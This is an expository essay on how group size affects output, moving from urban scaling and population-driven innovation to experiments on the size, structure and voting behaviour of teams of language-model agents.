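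However, people meet mainly in streets rather than evenly across the land. Each new inhabitant adds a stretch of street about as long as the distance between neighbours, √(A/N), so the total area of streets grows as N·√(A/N), or N^(5/6). Contacts per head grow as N divided by that area, or N^(1/6). If an average contact is worth the same everywhere, total output grows as N^(7/6), or about N^1.17.

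The theory predicts that a person in a city of 10 million has only about three times as many contacts as a person in a town of 10,000, even though the city has a thousand times as many people. By contrast, in the time-budget model of a team, everyone has to keep up with every new member.

In the theory, people need transport to make contacts, and the energy spent on it also grows as N^(7/6). If that energy outweighs the benefits of contact, a city may split into separate regions. The gains from size also disappear if people cannot travel beyond their own districts, because a large city then functions as a collection of separate towns.

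Phone records support the prediction about contacts. *The scaling of human interactions with city size* (Schläpfer, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2012) uses 15 months of calls among 1.6 million mobile phone users in Portugal, and treats two people as contacts if they called each other. Users in a city twice as large had about 9% more contacts (the paper gives 12%, but its fitted exponent of 1.12 implies 9%). People in Lisbon had about twice as many as people in Lixa, a town of 4,000. In towns and cities alike, any two of a person's contacts had about a one in four chance of being in contact with each other. City dwellers therefore know more people but still belong to close circles. The records cannot show whether the extra contacts raise wages.

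### Where a city ends and who lives in it

The exponents depend on where researchers draw a city's boundary. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013) drew more than 20,000 maps of the cities of England and Wales. For each map, they joined neighbouring census areas above a chosen population density, then added outlying areas that sent more than a chosen share of their commuters to the city. They varied both thresholds from map to map.

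Total income grew roughly in proportion to population on every map used, so income per person was no higher in larger cities. The exponent for patents varied with the map and with the minimum town size. It was above 1 when all towns of more than 10,000 people were included, but with a minimum of 50,000 it was not statistically distinguishable from 1. Centres of education and technology such as Cambridge, rather than the largest cities, had the most patents for their size.

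In *The hypothesis of urban scaling*, Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013) argued that badly drawn boundaries tend to hide gains from size. If a map merges two cities whose inhabitants rarely meet, the combined population is larger but people have no extra contacts, which pulls the exponent towards 1. Splitting one city into pieces can have the same effect.

This defence does not easily explain why income showed no gain from size on any of the many maps. Arcaute and colleagues suggest that London may tie the country together so closely that no map can divide it into separate cities. If so, contacts might still raise output, but population alone would not predict a city's income.

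Able people may also move to large cities, which would raise average wages there even if size made nobody more productive. Keuschnigg, Mutgan and Hedström (2019), in *Urban scaling and the regional divide*, used Swedish population registers to account for differences in who lives where. Social interaction explained only about half of the wage exponent, and the rest reflected population differences that arose as highly productive people moved to larger cities. *Scaling trajectories of cities* found that among Swedish-born men, the wage advantage of a city twice as large grew from 1.9% in 1990 to 3.9% in 2012, partly because talented people left small towns.

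*Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011) reports that city size predicted output per head only modestly, and had no significant effect once the analysis controlled for how much each city relied on specialist services. But specialists may need a large city to find enough clients. If so, controlling for specialist services removes part of the effect of size itself.

Chance could also make average wages appear to rise with city size. If a few people earn vastly more than everyone else, most small towns will have none of them, and their average wages will look low. *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias, 2024) gives a formula for when this matters. In a town of 10,000, one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale would have to multiply a wage by more than 70. Actual wages vary far less, so chance cannot explain much of the wage gap between small towns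 and large cities.

Their review puts the usual estimate for rich countries at an exponent of about 0.04 for productivity per head. On that estimate, a city twice as large is about 3% more productive, not 11%. The few studies of poorer countries find larger exponents, such as 0.17 in Africa and 0.19 in China, which imply productivity gains of 12% to 14% when a city doubles in size.

Even a real gain in productivity may not leave residents better off, because rents rise too. Economists expect people to keep moving to large cities until higher pay no longer makes up for higher rents and crowding. Musso, Rybski and colleagues (2026), in *Large cities lose their growth advantage as countries urbanize*, found that large cities grow fastest early in a country's urbanisation, and that cities of all sizes grow at similar rates later on. This would happen if the drawbacks of size had grown to match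 the benefits, though other causes could produce the same pattern.

### Ideas that everyone can use

Whole economies have another source of gains, which does not require people to live close together. Ideas are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once without using it up. Unlike a loaf of bread, which feeds one household, a recipe can serve every household at the same time.

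Suppose one person in 100,000 makes a useful discovery each year, and everyone in the population can use it. A population of one million then makes ten discoveries a year, and a population of ten million makes 100. Each person in the larger population has ten times as many new ideas to use, although people there are no more inventive.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used this argument to explain a million years of population growth. He assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. He also assumes that for most of history, when technology improved, population grew until income fell back to its old level. Together, these assumptions imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to population.

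| Year | Population (millions) | Growth afterwards (% a year) | Growth rate divided by population in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 1.1 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.3 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

If the model were exact, the last column would be constant. It varies by a factor of about eight, while population grows by a factor of more than 35,000. Population growth slowed after the 1960s, which Kremer attributed to richer people having fewer children. The earliest population figures are very rough, but three other sets of estimates gave similar results.

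Something other than the number of inventors could have made world population growth accelerate, and there is only one world history to examine. Kremer therefore also compared regions that lost contact when the sea rose at the end of the last ice age. Larger regions could support more people, so his model predicts that they would develop technology faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, the same order as their land areas. On Flinders Island, which is much smaller than Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

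The chance of four regions falling into that order at random is one in 24. But larger regions also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so land area could matter for reasons other than the number of inventors.

A country's size matters much less if it can use other countries' ideas. Kremer pointed out that Belgium was richer than Zaire despite having fewer people, because it was better able to use technology invented elsewhere. The simplest version of the model also assumes that twice as many people discover twice as much, which may not be true if researchers duplicate one another's work.

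### Skills that a small population can lose

The Tasmanians also lost skills, such as making bone tools. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Henrich proposed that the island had too few people to maintain difficult skills.

In Henrich's model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or insight. The more people try, the more likely it is that the best copy at least equals the original. Average skill changes in each generation by

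−c + s(0.58 + ln N)

where c is how far a typical copy falls short, s is how widely copies vary, and N is the number of people learning from one another. The skill improves only if N is greater than e^(c/s − 0.58). For an easy skill with c/s = 5, about 83 people are enough. A hard one with c/s = 9 needs about 4,500, close to the top of Kremer's range of 1,200 to 5,000 for the population of Tasmania.

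Vaesen's *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* objects that the model makes strong assumptions about how skill varies and how selectively people learn. If children learn mainly from their parents and not from the best toolmaker on the island, the number of other toolmakers matters much less. *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016) argues that evidence from hunter-gatherers does not support population size as the main explanation and points more strongly to the environment. Tasmania therefore illustrates how a small population could lose knowledge, but does not establish that this happened there.

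### Coordination through prices

People in a large economy also have to decide how to use its resources, and much of the knowledge they need is scattered. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, gave the example of a shipper who earns a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail half-empty. A central planner who works from statistics cannot use such knowledge, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality.

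Hayek's main example was tin. Suppose a mine closes, or someone finds a new use for the metal. Either event makes tin scarcer and raises its price. Tin users then use less of it or switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn. Hardly any of them need to know what happened, or even whether demand rose or supply fell.

Each firm that uses tin can watch one price instead of reading notices from all the others. The price leaves out nearly everything about the other firms, which is why it saves so much communication.

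Hayek acknowledged that the adjustments are imperfect and that the system works less well when prices are rigid. Prices also leave out effects that nobody pays for, such as the spread of infections. New AIDS cases were among the totals that grew faster than city population.

### Conditions for gains from size

A city of a million people contains many firms and households that can ignore most of the others. A newcomer is a possible customer, employee or friend, but nobody has to keep that person informed. Organisation theorists call this kind of system loosely coupled. In a team whose members all depend on one another, a newcomer takes some of everyone's time, whether or not the new contact is useful to them.

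Gains also depend on results that others can reuse with little effort. Someone can follow a published recipe without speaking to the cook. If every user needed an hour of the cook's time, the recipe would spread only as fast as the cook could teach it.

Finally, a large population gains more easily from its size when few decisions require general agreement. Two bakers in the same city can use different recipes, but two programmers whose features share the same code have to make compatible choices. Cities also face some decisions that require agreement, such as the route of a new railway, and in a larger city more people may have reason to object.

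## Experiments on the size of AI agent teams

A team of AI agents usually works on one result whose parts have to fit together, so it resembles a group of programmers sharing code more than the inhabitants of a city. It is also easier to experiment on than a human team, because an experimenter can give the same job to one copy of a language model and then to three, change only who may message whom, and read everything the agents write.

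### Five ways to organise the same agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) and a team structure. They used six benchmarks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A single agent worked through each task in one sequence of steps. In an independent team, three agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In a decentralised team, three agents read one another's work and debated it for three rounds. In a centralised team, an orchestrator directed three agents and combined their results, and the agents had no contact with one another. A hybrid team also had an orchestrator, but its three agents could exchange some messages directly.

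| Structure | Turns per task | Extra turns compared with one agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | – | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 45.2% |

Decentralised teams solved about one more task in a hundred than single agents did, but took 3.6 times as many turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Kim and colleagues call the extra turns coordination overhead. Every team in the table had three working agents, so the figures compare team structures more than team sizes.

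### Where teams gained and where they lost

The averages cover tasks with very different results. The changes below are percentages of a single agent's score, so +81% on financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% of the maximum score.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
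| Office work | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line jobs | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

The agents' records suggest why. To assess a merger, a single agent searched the news, then the company's filings, then other sources, and covered none of them in depth. In a centralised team, one agent read news and regulation, another read the filings and a third studied the effect on operations. Each could start without the others' findings, and the orchestrator combined their accounts.

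Crafting an item in the game Minecraft means carrying out a few actions in the right order. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved six blocks to the crafting grid and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The recipe took one instant search and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work.

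However, messages cannot explain the worst result, the independent teams' loss at crafting, because members of those teams exchanged none. More likely causes are that each member had fewer steps to work with and that nobody reconciled the three different outputs.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These factors estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, and do not count wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, about 1.2 times as often as single agents, which failed on 53.4%.

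### How equal the budgets were

A team that does three times as much work as one agent may outperform it for that reason alone. Kim and colleagues therefore aimed to give teams and single agents the same budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task.

Their other figures do not fit this easily. Single agents and centralised teams solved nearly the same share of tasks, but single agents solved 3.1 times as many per thousand tokens, which implies that the centralised teams used about three times as many tokens. The budget may have covered reasoning but not messages. The stated step limits also differ, with ten for a single agent and 27 for a decentralised team. In *PACE*, a method for auditing such comparisons, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) classes the study as only approximately matched, and on steps instead of tokens.

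Under the central rule of that method, a team's organisation did not help if the team did worse than one agent while using at least as many resources. If a team did better but used more resources, the extra resources may be the reason. The evidence for the losses at crafting is therefore stronger than the evidence for the gains in financial analysis, where a single agent with three times the tokens might have closed part of the gap.

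Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected 123 comparisons in which a team of AI agents had beaten a single attempt by one model. In 53 of them, the team was no longer ahead when the single model could make several attempts and combine them, for instance by a vote.

### The threshold near 45%

Kim and colleagues fitted an equation to all 260 configurations and concluded that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. This is plausible, since a team has fewer mistakes to correct when a single agent makes few.

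The statistical evidence for the threshold is weak. The threshold comes from dividing two coefficients, and the one for the number of agents is 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.16, so the data barely determine the threshold. The other coefficient measures how the value of extra agents changes with the single agent's success. It was significant in an ordinary test but not in two stricter ones, one that allowed for the similarity of results from the same benchmark and one that allowed for testing 19 terms at once.

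Only one term, the single agent's success rate by itself, passed both. Kim and colleagues cite this as confirmation of the threshold, but the term's coefficient is positive, which means that configurations score higher on benchmarks where one agent also scores higher. This would be true even if extra agents never stopped helping.

The measures of coordination also add little to the equation's predictive power. A version with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in results not used to fit it. The full version, with 20 parameters, explained 37.3%.

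The results for individual models are better evidence. GPT-5 nano fixed 5% of the software bugs alone and 35% in a centralised team, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70% to 50%. On average across all four team structures, models that scored below 45% alone gained 15 percentage points from teamwork on software bugs and 3 points on command-line jobs. Models that scored 45% or more lost about 13 points on software bugs and 16 on command-line jobs.

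Each of those scores is based on only 20 tasks. Chance also exaggerates the pattern, because a model that scored high alone partly by luck will tend to score lower in every other test, with or without other agents. The direction of the pattern is believable, but the 45% threshold is too uncertain to use for planning. The true threshold depends on both the model and the task, so a stronger model can exceed it on today's tasks and fall below it on harder ones.

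Kim and colleagues also tried three models released after those they had used to fit the equation. On web research, GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone and 48% in its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. These relative gains of 7%, 39% and 41% fit the general idea that a team helps most where one agent does badly. But the equation predicted that the hybrid structure would be best for all three models, and it was best for none of them.

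### A law for the number of turns

Kim and colleagues summarise the cost of coordination in a formula for the number of turns that n agents take:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The number of turns would grow in proportion to the number of agents if the exponent were 1, and roughly in proportion to the number of pairs of agents if it were 2. The formula gives 24 turns for three agents, 36 for four and 157 for ten. If ten agents shared 4,800 tokens over 157 turns, they would have about 31 tokens per turn, roughly one sentence, compared with about 670 per turn for a single agent. Kim and colleagues conclude that, on a fixed token budget, teams of more than three or four agents have too little left for reasoning.

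But the formula rests on averages for teams of one to four agents, and it does not separate the effect of team size from that of structure. Independent teams of three took 11.4 turns and decentralised teams of three took 26.1, so changing the structure more than doubled the number of turns. Only the teams of four had an orchestrator, so going from three agents to four also changed the structure. These data are not enough to estimate how many turns ten independent agents would take, but 157 is surely far too many.

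The limit of three or four agents also depends on the token budget. The single agent that built and repaired software in *Relic* used 3.4 million tokens a run, about 700 times as many as in this experiment.

### Changing the number of agents

In a smaller set of runs, Kim and colleagues varied the team size from one agent to nine, and the results contradict a general ceiling of three or four agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is stronger alone, peaked at a smaller size when its agents debated, and gained little beyond five agents in centralised teams. The most accurate team may be smaller for a stronger model, as in the earlier calculation of how many people should look for one right answer, but two models from one company are weak evidence for this.

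*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested every team size from one to eight with a simpler design. Copies of one model took turns writing messages for three rounds, each reading all the earlier messages first, and then the first agent gave the answer. Two agents write six messages and eight agents write 24. Because agents reread all the earlier messages before writing a new one, the total number of message readings rises from 15 to 276.

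Small versions of the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models never scored higher in teams than alone. The large versions often improved as the team grew, then declined beyond a team size that varied with the subject. On abstract algebra, the large Llama model scored 27 percentage points lower with eight agents than with one.

Longer conversations are harder for a model to read, so Li and colleagues repeated part of the test with neutral filler text added to make the conversations equally long for every team size. The large Qwen model still scored 61% on algebra with two agents, 73% with four and 65% with eight, so length alone did not cause the decline from four agents to eight. The evidence is slight, however, because the teams answered only 17 questions per subject, three times each, and the difference between four agents and eight was four answers out of 51.

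In both earlier experiments, all the agents received the same problem. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), working at Harvard and NTT Research, gave each agent different evidence. They hid a national flag and showed each agent one sixteenth of it. The agents, all copies of GPT-4o, then talked in random pairs, in which one told the other its guess and a reason. Each agent remembered only its last eight messages. Groups ranged from 4 to 128 agents, and larger groups had more conversations.

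The average share of agents who ended with the right country was highest in groups of 16. Groups of four agreed on a wrong country in 26% to 34% of runs, depending on how strictly one defines agreement. Groups of 128 never did so, but 57% to 60% of them ended split between answers, usually the right country and one with a similar flag.

For example, suppose 30% of the pieces point clearly to the true country, 15% point clearly to a rival, and the rest could belong to several flags. A group of four has a 24% chance of containing no agent with good evidence for the truth, and may then agree on any answer. A group of 16 almost always contains an agent with that evidence, but it also has a 93% chance of containing one whose piece points to the rival, and neither will give way. In a very large group, both camps are always present and keep persuading undecided agents.

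This explains the shift from false agreement to division, but does not fully explain the peak at 16 agents. In Pavlova and Tanaka's mathematical version, more evidence alone never lowers average accuracy. It produces a peak, at 32 agents, only when it includes the mix of evidence each group happened to receive.

The best size also depends on the group's purpose. An operator who mainly wants to avoid having every agent agree on a wrong answer should prefer 128 agents to 16. Instructions mattered at least as much as group size. In groups of eight whose members could see all the current guesses, instructions that gave more weight to other agents' guesses raised the average share of agents with the right answer from 54% to 81%.

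In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) found a best size near eight, but only as measured by tokens per agent. They had between 1 and 32 agents, all running the model Kimi K2, develop eight kinds of web application. Tokens per agent fell at first, reached a minimum at six to eight agents and then rose, while total tokens rose throughout.

This minimum can arise even when teamwork brings no gain. For example, a project might need 640,000 tokens of planning whatever the team's size, while each of its n agents uses 50,000 tokens on its own work and coordination uses 10,000n² tokens in total.

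| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |
| 8 | 1,680,000 | 210,000 |
| 16 | 4,000,000 | 250,000 |

Teams of eight use the fewest tokens per agent because the tokens used for planning are spread across more agents, but they use 2.4 times as many tokens in total as a single agent. If every team delivered the same application, the single agent would be the most efficient. Adding an agent that did nothing would also lower the average. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out quality and speed, and tokens per working application would be more useful. They also tried a version of Brooks's surgical team, which matched other systems on quality and token use but took longer.

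### When no agent has all the information

One use for a team is a job that involves more material than one model can take in. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this use by dividing data equally among 2 to 100 agents and asking every agent for an answer that depended on all the data. The agents chose what to send and to whom. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent could collect a partial result from each of the others. In the hardest, such as sorting a long list, any agent might need data from any other.

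The total amount of data grew with the team, so success would have fallen even with perfect coordination. Liu and colleagues therefore also gave all the data to one agent. The results below are for the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

| Number of shares of data | Easiest tasks, one agent | Easiest tasks, team | Hardest tasks, one agent | Hardest tasks, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 82% | 80% | 41% |
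| 10 | 77% | 51% | 60% | 9% |
| 50 | 33% | 18% | 27% | 0% |
| 100 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

On the easiest tasks, the team's success fell from 82% to 10%. The single agent's fell almost as far, so most of the team's drop was due to the larger amount of data. Coordination made pairs 15% less successful than the single agent and teams of 100 half as successful. On the hardest tasks, it cut success to about half the single agent's in pairs and to zero in teams of 50 or more.

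The agents tried to talk to only some of their colleagues. With the strongest of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, each agent sent about 3 messages in a pair, 14 in a team of 20, and still 14 in a team of 100. The number of contacts per developer also levelled off in large open-source projects, but those developers could ignore most of their colleagues, whereas these agents needed everyone's data. One agent answered after hearing from 28 of 100 colleagues, and reported 208 when the correct answer was 114. Agents answered early like this in 37% of the runs that Liu and colleagues examined. In 29%, an agent had all the data it needed but calculated wrongly.

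A single agent beat the team in every row of the table, so none of these tasks needed a team. The experiment did not test jobs with too much material for any one model to handle, where even a team that succeeds one time in ten would do better than a single agent.

### Fixed and unlimited budgets

Some of the disagreement about the best size comes from what each experiment holds fixed. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, analysed agents that read and reason within one limited number of tokens, W. If the question and instructions take q tokens and each colleague's message takes m, an agent in a group of n has this much room left for its own reasoning:

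W − q − (n − 1)m

Suppose W is 4,000, q is 300 and m is 400. An agent then has 3,700 tokens for reasoning when it works alone, 2,100 in a group of five and 500 in a group of nine. If a solution takes about 1,000 tokens to work out, the group of nine will mostly fail, however able its members are. Accuracy rises with group size as more answers are combined, then falls when agents have too few tokens left for reasoning. For a small Qwen model on school mathematics, the formula gave a peak at about five agents.

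With W at 40,000, an agent in the group of nine still has 36,500 tokens left, and the group size at which lack of room makes output peak is much larger. In tests with five open models, Nguyen and colleagues found that combining answers by vote without discussion usually matched or beat debate. The gap was widest when tokens were scarce and almost vanished when they were plentiful.

Kim and colleagues intended an even stricter limit, a fixed total of tokens for the whole team. Three agents then start with a third of the tokens each and use some of those to read one another's messages. Such an experiment shows how best to use a fixed number of tokens. If each new agent brings its own budget, the experiment shows what a team can achieve when someone is willing to pay for the extra tokens. A larger team can be the best choice in the second case but not in the first.

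A physics project with a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, illustrates the second case. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhancement of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), up to 48 agents searched for ways to make a fragile quantum state of electrons more robust, that is, to enlarge its energy gap from a given starting point. The agents had no assigned roles and no orchestrator. They posted ideas and results on a shared board, and a program checked every candidate.

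Six agents working in isolation enlarged the gap by factors of 1.1 to 3.2, while a team of 18 enlarged it by a factor of 10.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a larger token budget did not cause the team's advantage, because each member used fewer tokens than an isolated agent. This rules out a larger budget per agent but not a larger total budget, since 18 agents can easily use more tokens than one. A fairer comparison would be between the team and the best of 18 isolated agents.

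The records suggest that messages between agents helped in a way that more attempts would not have. One agent found a change that gave a gain of a factor of 1.3, and another raised the gain to 2.4. A third combined the kinds of change that six agents had found and eventually reached 10.6. Large gains required adjusting two sets of numbers together, which 45% of the team's trials did, compared with fewer than 1% of the isolated agents' trials.

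### Which features of a task matter

Difficulty is a poor guide to whether a team will help. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a complexity score. Financial analysis scored 0.41 and Minecraft crafting 0.42, yet teams gained most on financial analysis and lost most on Minecraft crafting. The score is also partly circular, because it is based in part on how badly teams had done on the benchmark.

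Whether the steps must be done in order distinguishes those two cases better. Three agents can read three kinds of financial document at once, but no agent can craft an item before the materials are in place. This is Amdahl's distinction between divisible and sequential work, except that here splitting sequential work among agents lowered their success instead of just failing to raise it.

The number of tools an agent can use may also matter. Kim and colleagues found that inefficient team structures reduced performance more on tasks with many tools, but that result also does not hold when the test accounts for similarities within each benchmark. The office tasks had the most tools of any benchmark, at 16, and decentralised teams did slightly better on them than single agents.

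The value of communication also depends on whether the agents know different things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent has the same evidence, no exchange of messages can add information about the answer. Discussion can still help, because a model may notice on a second reading what it missed on the first, but a single agent could do that rereading alone. If the evidence is divided among the agents, they may need messages to find the answer. Suppose three agents each hold a 0 or a 1 and have to say whether the total is odd. Two agents who share their numbers still know nothing about the answer until they learn the third number, which determines it.

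When evidence is divided among agents, they need to exchange messages, but they may not use them well. Liu and colleagues gave 100 agents a larger version of this odd-or-even puzzle. The agents submitted 12 different answers, although 86 of them agreed on one. Each agent had to combine every contribution correctly, and a single mistake made the result wrong.

The physics agents had an easier task in this respect. Any agent could build on another's partial result without knowing what the other 16 were doing, and the checking program rejected candidates that failed its tests. The agents did not have to agree on anything, because the best result counted no matter which agent found it.

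## Why copies of one model count for less than their number

Most questions have no checking program like the one in the physics project, so groups of agents often settle them by voting. A vote corrects mistakes only if the voters make different ones, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

### When a vote is better than its voters

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each voter independently has probability p of choosing the right one. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the group grows, but if p is below one half, adding voters lowers that chance. When p = 0.6, a majority of three voters is right 65% of the time, a majority of nine 73%, and a majority of 101 98%.

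This result assumes that the voters judge independently. If all 101 always gave the same answer, their majority would be right 60% of the time, the same as a single voter. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds make mistakes but still do better than small groups.

For example, suppose each voter has a 70% chance of being right on four questions out of five, but only a 20% chance on the fifth, which is misleading. The average is still 60%. Nine voters now reach the right answer 72% of the time, almost as often as before, but 101 voters reach it only 80% of the time. A larger group would do no better, because the majority is almost always wrong on the misleading questions.

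### Effective team size

Survey statisticians have long corrected for this problem. Ten people from one household give a pollster less information than ten strangers would, and a formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook is used to calculate how many strangers would give the same amount.

To apply it to agents, score each one 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A single score has variance p(1 − p), and the average of m independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/m. Now suppose that any two of n agents have scores with correlation ρ. Each agent contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total score, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds another ρp(1 − p). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

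p(1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The effective team size is the number of independent agents whose average would vary by the same amount:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 30 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Ceiling | none | 10 | 2 |

The formula is Amdahl's law with the correlation ρ in place of the sequential share of a job, so a group of any size supplies at most as much evidence as 1/ρ independent agents. At a correlation of 0.5, thirty agents supply slightly less evidence than two independent ones.

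Effective team size measures how much the average score varies, not how often the majority is right. In the example with misleading questions, ρ is one sixth, so the effective size of a crowd cannot exceed six independent voters. Six such voters would be right 68% of the time, with ties settled by a coin toss, but the large crowd is right 80% of the time.

### Thirty copies in a debate

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, let the correlation itself depend on team size:

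ρ = c·n^(−β)

If β = 0, the correlation is the same in every team, and effective size cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, effective size grows only about as fast as n^β, so at β = 0.25, doubling effective size takes 16 times as many agents. If β is 1 or more, effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents. The paper's title refers to Ringelmann's rope-pullers, though these agents lose independence rather than effort.

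The main experiments used up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The copies answered 1,017 hard arithmetic problems, 724 exam questions and 198 graduate-level science questions. The exam and science questions each had four options. Each copy first answered alone, then revised its answer twice. The team's answer was the most common final answer.

In a debate, each agent read the other agents' answers and reasons before revising its own. This gave it both new information and a second look at the question, so two control conditions separated these effects. In one, the agent saw only its own previous answer, presented as a colleague's. In the other, it saw colleagues' answers to unrelated questions.

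Bertalanič and Fortuna measured the diversity of the final answers as 2^H, where H is the entropy of the answers in bits. A unanimous team scores 1, a team split evenly between two answers scores 2, and a team with thirty different answers scores 30.

| Effective number of agents in a team of 30 | Debate | Own answer only | Unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 1.8 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
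| Exam questions | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Science questions | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

On arithmetic, β was about 0.25 in both control conditions and almost zero in debate. Letting the agents read one another's answers therefore almost stopped the slow growth seen in the controls.

However, most of the diversity that debate removed was of little use, because it consisted of different wrong answers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured the correlation in whether agents were right, the effective number of agents had a ceiling in every condition, about 1.1 in arithmetic debates and 1.4 in the controls. Accuracy was also similar, with teams of 30 solving 26% of the arithmetic problems after debate and 28% after rereading their own answers, compared with 10% before any revision. The improvement therefore came from reconsidering the problem rather than from seeing other agents' answers. It may have been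 so large because the instructions told agents to answer before giving their reasoning.

Restricting who reads whom preserves diversity only if the agents don't compensate with more rounds. Reading four colleagues once produced roughly the same agreement as reading one colleague four times, and the difference was smaller in longer exchanges.

Among debating teams, only a mixture of models raised the ceiling. With equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents, the fitted ceiling on arithmetic rose from 1.7 to 2.9. The measured value for 30 agents rose less, from 1.8 to 2.3, so the fitted curve overstates the benefit. With mixing, β stayed at zero, which means that there was still a ceiling.

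Nearly all the models in these experiments had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the questions were short, with known answers. The agents had no tools and no separate roles. Copies of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with one another even more than copies of the smaller one did. This is not necessarily a defect, because thirty agents that all find the right answer also score 1 for diversity.

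### Debate or a simple vote

If discussion makes agents more alike, a vote before the discussion might work just as well. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two using five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks.

| Average accuracy | One agent | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

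The vote helped most where wrong answers were scattered. On arithmetic, it raised Qwen's accuracy from 81% to 99%, because five copies that miscalculate rarely arrive at the same wrong number. The right answer can then win without a majority, as long as it is the most common. On medical questions with a few fixed options, the vote added less than one percentage point.

Choi and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, debate does not change an agent's expected accuracy. Their model treats an agent's belief much like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each answer. The agent draws a ball to decide what to answer, and adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer it sees. Suppose 60 of its 100 balls have the colour of the right answer, and a colleague is also right 60% of the time. The ball added for the colleague's answer then has a 60% chance of being the right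 colour, so the expected share stays at 60%. Any one debate may still raise or lower the agent's accuracy.

The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore arguments. If a correct argument is more persuasive than a wrong one, debate can help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory in which debate can outperform a vote if at least one early answer points strongly to the truth. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that gains from debate were larger where the opening answers offered more correct proposals to build on.

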